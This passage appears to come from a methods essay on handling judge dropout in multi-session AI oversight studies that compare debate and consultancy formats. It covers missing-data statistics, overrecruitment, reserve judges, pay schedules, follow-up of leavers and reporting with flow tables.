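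Song's main proposal is even less feasible. It uses conformal prediction, which turns any prediction into a range. In the basic method, the team trains a model on some judges, measures its errors on a separate set of judges, and uses the size of those errors to set a margin around each new prediction. Song extends this to judges who dropped out, giving more weight to the remaining judges who resemble them, to produce a range for how much each dropout would have gained from one condition over the other.

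The method still assumes that scores are missing at random. It also splits the data several times, and Song's simulations start at 500 people. The basic form needs at least 19 judges in the second set to give a finite 95% range. Even when the method works, the ranges can be wide. If two scores from the same judge are each based on 48 questions and the judge is right about 80% of the time, chance alone makes the ideal range for the difference about 32 percentage points wide.

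Exact tests suit small groups better because they don't depend on large-sample approximations. *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (Chang and Yu, 2026) offers one for the same people that Lee bounds describe, called always-reporters, who would finish under either condition. Under monotonicity, any judge who finished consultancy must be an always-reporter. Each of the ten who finished debate could be an always-reporter or someone who would have quit consultancy, so there are 1,024 possible ways to label them.

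For each labelling, the test calculates a p-value, which is the probability that random assignment alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It then reports the largest of these p-values. If the format makes no difference to any always-reporter, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however small the study. A computer can check 1,024 labellings quickly, but some of the simulated studies with 100 people took many hours.

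Taking the largest p-value makes the test very cautious. In a simulation with 100 people and no effect, it gave a false alarm in 0.2% of studies instead of the permitted 5%. It detected an effect of one standard deviation 92% of the time, but an effect that large would be about 15 points of judging accuracy, and Chang and Yu didn't simulate smaller effects. In the worked example, one labelling treats all ten debate judges as always-reporters, which gives the ordinary comparison and a p-value of about 0.5. The test's p-value therefore can't be lower than that.

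A team that has matched its judges in pairs can still use the scores of judges whose partners drop out. Suppose it forms ten pairs with similar entry scores and assigns one member of each to debate and the other to consultancy. If four judges from different pairs then leave, the usual paired analysis also discards their partners and uses only 12 of the 16 remaining judges. Heß and Schmidt (2026), in *Don't Drop the Singletons*, show how to keep the partners by combining the differences within complete pairs with a comparison of the judges left without partners, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Their test is also exact in small samples. It requires dropout to be unrelated to the format and to how the judges would have scored, so they recommend reporting the result alongside bounds that don't need that assumption.

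A study with 20 judges can support a plain account of each loss. The team can list the early scores of the two people who left, calculate the bounds by hand, and report that those two would have needed to average 90.5% to erase the gap. It can also make fairly firm statements about the accuracy of its own pool of judges if very few verdicts are missing, as in the main test by Khan and colleagues.

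## How can a study lose fewer judges and make its losses visible?

A team that wants 40 judges at session six can start with more than 40. If 93% of judges return from each session to the next, about 70% will reach session six, so the number the team needs at session one is

40 / 0.93^5 = 57.5, or 58 judges

This is called overrecruitment. *Participant recruitment and retention in randomised controlled trials of melanoma surveillance* is a review of 21 skin cancer trials, and it lists five that overrecruited to allow for losses of 10% to 25%.

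The formula gives an average, so a team that starts with 58 judges has about a 40% chance of finishing with fewer than 40. It would need to start with about 64 to be 90% sure that at least 40 will finish. Total pay rises proportionally less than the number of judges, because those who leave are no longer paid. The 58 judges would attend about 292 sessions in total, compared with 240 for 40 judges who all stayed.

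A constant return rate is also a simplification. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* reports that in Mechanical Turk studies, about 63% of people complete the first follow-up on average, and about 79% complete later ones. At those rates, the team would need about 160 judges. Weekly sessions should have higher return rates, since these fall as the gaps between sessions get longer, but assuming 93% without a pilot would be rash.

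### More judges of the same kind

Recruiting extra judges restores precision but doesn't reduce selection bias. In the example where weaker judges leave faster, 55% reach session six, so the team would have to start with 73 judges to finish with 40. Those 40 would still average 74.1%, whereas the whole group would have averaged 70%. The standard error would fall from about 3.8 points with 22 remaining judges to 2.8 with 40, making the team more confident in a biased estimate.

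Giving the remaining judges more questions is a poor substitute for the judges who left. When judges differ in skill, the uncertainty in their average has two sources:

variance of the average = (variance in skill + luck variance per question / questions per judge) / number of judges

Suppose judges average 70% correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the variance in skill is 100 and the variance from luck is about 2,000 per question. With 40 judges answering 48 questions each, the standard error is 1.88 points. If 12 judges leave at random, it rises to 2.25. Extra questions reduce only the variance from luck, so even if the remaining 28 judges answered an unlimited number, the standard error would still be 1.89 points. Longer sessions might also cause more judges to drop out.

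Extra questions are more useful when every judge works under both formats, because general skill then largely cancels out of the comparison. The remaining variation comes from luck and from differences in how much each judge gains from one format over the other.

### Reserves, replacements and trial periods

Before random assignment, the team can safely replace anyone who declines with the next person on the waiting list, because neither has been assigned a format yet.

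Replacing people who drop out after assignment can hide uneven dropout between groups. In the experiment by Ritchey and colleagues on pay and instructions, each of four groups had 40 places, and when someone dropped out, Prolific offered their place to a new person. Forty people in every group finished the first part, but 24 people had dropped out of one low-pay group during that part, compared with 11 in the matching high-pay group. Ritchey and colleagues report these numbers, but a paper that gave only the final group sizes would make it look as if nobody had dropped out.

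Replacements also tend to leave for the same reasons as the judges they replaced. In the earlier example with unequal dropout, consultancy keeps 90% of its strong judges and half of its weak ones. If the team keeps filling the empty places from the same pool, about 64 of the final 100 judges will be strong, and consultancy will score 72.9%, the same false result as before.

Reserve judges are better than a waiting list if the team randomly assigns them to formats along with everyone else at the start. It could assign 25 people to each format, start 20 of them and pay the other five a small retainer. When a debate judge leaves, the first debate reserve steps in, so the replacement's format was still randomly assigned. But reserves start with less practice, and the format that loses more judges will use more reserves. The main analysis should still account for everyone who started. A team that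 can afford to start all 50 at once has little reason to hold any back.

A run-in is a trial period before the draw. The team might ask everyone to attend two ordinary weekly sessions, judging AI answers in neither format. Judges would receive their normal pay, with no pass mark and no bonus for accuracy. People who find they dislike the work or can't spare the evenings then leave before the team assigns them a format. In the 40-judge example, with a two-session run-in and the draw at session three, about nine of the 18 losses would come before the draw.

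The drawback of a run-in is that it leaves a narrower group of judges. In that example, the judges who reach session three average 71.7% instead of 70%, because more of the weaker ones have already dropped out during the run-in. A run-in also can't identify people who would tolerate ordinary judging but quit over debate. The training and filtering weeks used by Khan and colleagues served partly as a run-in, though they also removed people deliberately.

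Randomising later can limit dropout after assignment, even without a run-in. Murphy, Gillies and Shiely (2023), in *How do trial teams plan for retention during the design stage*, quote one surgical trial that randomised patients on arrival in the operating theatre for this reason. An oversight platform could likewise assign the format when a judge opens the first real session, so that judges who never show up are not assigned one.

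Asking people whether they will stay is less reliable. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 96% of participants said they intended to complete the second of two sessions, but only 42% did. It may be more useful to ask applicants whether they would accept either format. Two of the melanoma trials checked that people had no preference between treatments before assigning them to one. In a study that forbids half its judges to use AI, the same check would protect the comparison by turning away many keen users of AI.

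| Approach | What the team gains | Who is missing, or what remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overrecruitment | Precision | The same kinds of people still leave |
| Replacement before the draw | Full groups and a fair comparison | People who decline the workload |
| Replacement after the draw | Full groups | Newcomers collect in the format that loses more judges |
| Reserves included in the draw | Full groups, with formats set by chance | Reserves have had less practice, and selective dropout continues |
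| Run-in | Early losses come before the draw | People who can't or won't last the trial weeks |

### What brings people back?

Most of the randomised evidence on retention comes from medicine, and it is weak. *Strategies that might help to encourage people to continue to participate*, a review by the health research organisation Cochrane, gathered 81 retention trials. They supported 52 comparisons between strategies, none with high certainty and four with moderate certainty. In those four, self-sampling kits, a pen given at recruitment, and a payment combined with a reminder or advance notice probably improved retention, while asking people to keep a diary probably reduced it. Most of the trials tested ways to get postal questionnaires returned. Few tested ways to get people back to a site, which is closer to what a weekly judging session requires.

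Paying participants has better evidence behind it than most retention strategies. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (Gkekas, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined result from three trials in which payment raised retention by 20% relative to no payment (95% confidence interval 6% to 36%). *Financial incentives (ID RET11)* (Ostrovska, 2023) estimates a gain of 7 percentage points (4 to 11), with low certainty. If a study would otherwise keep 65% of its participants, payment would raise that to 78% under the first estimate and 72% under the second. Larger payments also seem to work better than smaller ones. An earlier review, summarised in *Interventions to improve recruitment and retention in clinical trials*, found that larger payments raised questionnaire response by 12% in relative terms, but that gifts and donations to charity had no clear benefit.

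Paid judges already expect money, so the more relevant comparison is between lower and higher pay. Ritchey and colleagues advertised either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for a two-part study lasting half an hour. Dropout was 40% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one. This is better evidence about finishing a session than about returning for another, because 65 of the 73 dropouts left during the first part, which required people to install software. Eighty people at each rate finished the first part, and seven at the lower rate and one at the higher rate then failed to complete the second.

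Auer and colleagues offered 359 people on Mechanical Turk $0.50, $1 or $2 to complete a half-hour questionnaire, and the same amount, twice as much or four times as much to repeat it weeks later.

| Pay for the first session | Returned for the same pay | Returned for double | Returned for four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

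Quadrupling the pay brought back many more people, but doubling it made little difference. How the money was divided may matter too. Half of those offered $0.50 and then $2 returned, compared with 45% of those offered $2 both times, even though the second group stood to earn $4 instead of $2.50. But each group had only about 40 people, so any one percentage could be off by 15 points. The researchers also posted the nine offers one after another between January and May, with the pay visible, so different offers may have attracted different people. This makes the result weaker evidence than random assignment would give. Pay was also low across all the offers, with most people earning under $6 an hour.

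Better pay did not obviously retain people who were more careful. Those who returned had passed about as many attention checks in the first session as those who did not return (correlation −0.06).

Better pay is also unlikely to be the cheapest way to improve precision. If a pay rise increased the weekly return rate from 93% to 97%, the team could start with 47 judges instead of 58, and the saving would cover a rise of about 12%. But the rise would have to cut weekly losses by more than half, and in the experiment by Ritchey and colleagues, doubling pay reduced losses by only about two-fifths. The stronger argument for paying more is that it can reduce bias, which overrecruitment can't do. Lowering pay risks increasing bias, and METR's pay cut contributed to the refusals in its second experiment.

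Evidence on the timing of payments is mixed. *Conditional versus non-conditional incentives to maximise return of participant completed questionnaires* compared giving vouchers at recruitment with giving them once a form came back. It found no clear difference in retention, though the trial was small, and paying in advance cost about £23 more for every diary received. In *The benefits of in situ reporting*, 610 public transport passengers could answer repeated surveys, and those paid by the day took part on 45% more days than those paid by the survey. An oversight team might therefore do better to pay by the session than by the verdict. But *The effect of remuneration schedule on data completion and retention*, a study of pregnant women, switched partway through from a fixed sum per visit to payment for each questionnaire completed, and retention did not change. The study wasn't randomised,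 so other changes over time could have hidden an effect.

Reminders were the most common single retention strategy in the trial protocols that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, but the Cochrane evidence on how well most kinds work is very uncertain. Telephone reminders may work much better than postal ones. The Cochrane review has no evidence on convenient appointment times and similar help. Flexible scheduling still seems sensible for judges with jobs and children, provided the team offers it equally in every format.

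Oversight researchers could improve this evidence by testing retention strategies in their own studies, for instance by randomly choosing which judges get a phone call before each session. One study of 40 judges would reveal very little, because detecting a rise in retention from 70% to 80% takes about 290 people in each group. Several teams would have to run the same test and pool the results.

### Attendance pay and accuracy pay

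Paying judges for accuracy encourages effort, but it also gives weak judges a reason to leave. A team can reduce this problem by paying separately for attendance. Suppose a session has eight questions and each right answer earns $5. A judge who is right 60% of the time earns $24 on average, and one who is right 80% of the time earns $32. If the team instead pays $24 for attending and 75 cents for each right answer, the two judges earn $27.60 and $28.80 on average. The total cost is almost the same, and the weaker judge now has nearly as much reason to return as the stronger one.

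This arrangement also makes it easier for a careless judge to stay and collect the fee, so the team should write a rule for detecting skimming before the study begins and apply it the same way to both formats. The team can hold accuracy bonuses until the end so that judges who do badly aren't reminded of it every week, as long as it still pays those who leave early what they earned.

Completion bonuses raise a harder problem. Research ethics committees generally expect people to be free to withdraw without penalty, and a large enough bonus starts to work like a penalty. Consider three schedules that all pay $180 for six sessions:

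| Schedule | Pay lost by leaving after session five |
|---|---|
| $30 a session | $30 |
| $20 for the first session, rising by $4 each time to $40 | $40 |
| $10 a session and $120 for finishing | $130 |

Under the last schedule, a judge who has done five-sixths of the work has received $50. Some online studies have held back even more of the pay. Ritchey and colleagues paid nothing until people had completed both parts, and still lost between 23% and 44% of each group. In *Attrition from Web-Based Cognitive Testing*, participants earned £4 for completing four daily sessions, and those who left early without giving a reason got nothing. Auer and colleagues, by contrast, told people that skipping the second session would not affect their pay for the first.

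There is little research on when encouragement becomes pressure. *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* covers 145 studies, only 17 of which examined ethical outcomes such as whether payment had compromised people's decisions. A rising pay schedule seems the safer choice, because people who leave lose only the pay for work they haven't done. It may also give better data, because a judge who stays only for the $120 has an incentive to rush through the last session.

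### Following up a few people thoroughly

Some judges will leave no matter how much the team pays. The team can then contact a random sample of those who left and try hard to get a final result from each one. Lo and colleagues describe this approach, called double sampling, and note that a team can offer larger incentives to people it contacts again.

Suppose 200 judges start a study. At session six, 140 remain and average 76%. The team picks 15 of the 60 leavers at random and offers each of them $100 to judge the session-six questions in their original format. All 15 agree, and they average 64%. Because they are a random sample, they can stand in for all 60:

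estimated accuracy = 0.70 × 76 + 0.30 × 64 = 72.4%

The survivors' average was therefore about 3.6 points too high. The correction relies on only 15 people, but the corrected average has a standard error of only about 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the survivors alone.

Contacting 15 of the leavers properly is better than sending one email to all 60. If 20 answered the email, they would probably be the friendliest or least busy, and so would not represent the other 40. Offering $100 to all 60 would also cost up to $6,000, instead of $1,500 for the 15.

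The method still helps if a few people can't be found. Suppose 12 of the 15 take part and average 64%, and the other three would have scored between 50% and 100%. Accuracy for the full group then lies between 71.6% and 74.6%, before allowing for chance. Without any follow-up, the same assumption about all 60 leavers would give a range of 68.2% to 83.2%.

A judge who returns for $100 may read more carefully than before, or may be out of practice, so the result describes how leavers judge under those conditions. A team comparing two formats needs a separate sample of leavers from each. If a study has only ten leavers, the team should try to reach all of them.

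A cheaper option is an exit task. When a judge gives notice, the team can offer a small payment for judging four more questions and stating the main reason for leaving. Four answers reveal almost nothing about one person, but if all 60 leavers gave them, their average would have a standard error of about three points. Like a last score carried forward, this average will be too low if judges were still learning. The task also misses people who stop answering emails. To cover them, the team could put a few comparable questions at the start of every session, so that anyone who disappears has left a recent result.

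Murphy and colleagues found that only 13.7% of 722 protocols for full-scale trials included a plan for collecting outcomes from people who stopped or departed from the planned treatment. An oversight team should ask judges at enrolment, while they are still responding to messages, for permission to offer them an exit task and contact them once afterwards.

### Reporting every loss

The current standard for reporting randomised trials is a 30-item checklist with a flow diagram, set out by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. It asks for the number of people in each group who were assigned, who received the intended treatment and who entered the main analysis, along with every later loss or exclusion and the reason for it. It also asks how many people had data at each time point. A multi-session study can meet that last request with a count for every session. For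 the invented study of 40 judges, it would look like this:

| Session | Completed, of 20 assigned to debate | Completed, of 20 assigned to consultancy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 18 | Three no-shows |
| 2 | 19 | 17 | One consultancy judge quits partway through |
| 3 | 19 | 17 | Nothing |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | One debate judge and three consultancy judges withdraw; two debate judges are away |
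| 5 | 18 | 14 | The two absent judges return |
| 6 | 17 | 13 | The team has removed one judge from each format for speed |

The two replacements in consultancy belong on a separate line, and the 18 applicants lost before the draw belong above the table, along with the reasons they were lost.

Reports should avoid the phrase "lost to follow-up" unless they define it. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* found that trials use it inconsistently, and suggests counting people who missed the main outcome measurement separately from those who stopped the treatment.

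The checklist asks for the starting characteristics of each group. An oversight team should also report them separately for the judges who stayed and those who left. Suppose the 17 debate judges who reached session six had averaged 9.1 out of 12 on the entry test, and the three who left had averaged 8.7. Suppose also that the 13 consultancy judges who stayed had averaged 9.4, and the seven who left had averaged 8.3. The groups are too small to prove anything, but a reader can see that consultancy may have lost more of its weaker judges, and in which direction that would bias the result.

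The checklist also covers where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, who is included in each analysis, how the team handled missing data, and what it changed after the study began. Before anyone sees the results, an oversight team's plan should specify the speed cutoff for removing judges, the number of sessions that counts as completion, the score for a missing verdict, and the last date for replacing judges.

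Lo and colleagues offer two useful ways to display the losses, and free software that draws both. One, an attrition timeline, plots the number or share of missing participants against the questions in the order people met them, with a line for each condition and a vertical mark where the treatment began. In the invented study, the consultancy line would rise at question 14, when one judge closed the browser, and again at question 25, after three withdrew. The debate line would rise at question 25 and fall back at question 33, when the two absent judges returned.

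The other display gives each participant a row and each question a column, and shades the missing cells. It can reveal causes that don't show up in totals. In a made-up example from Lo and colleagues, a solid block of neighbouring rows in the treatment group is shaded, which suggests that a technical fault affected people who enrolled around the same time.

Readers can draw these plots themselves if the team releases judge-level data. The 2025 checklist covers this by asking where people can find anonymised individual records and the analysis code. The file should have a row for every question assigned to every judge, including unanswered questions, with the format, session, verdict and reason for any gap. No-shows then appear as 48 empty rows instead of being left out. In a small study, colleagues might recognise the one judge who left in week four because of illness, so broad categories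 are safer than exact reasons.

Lo and colleagues warn that some survey companies pass on only completed responses, and they advise negotiating in advance for at least basic data on people who started and didn't finish. An oversight team that hires its judges through a platform should arrange to get this data before the first session.
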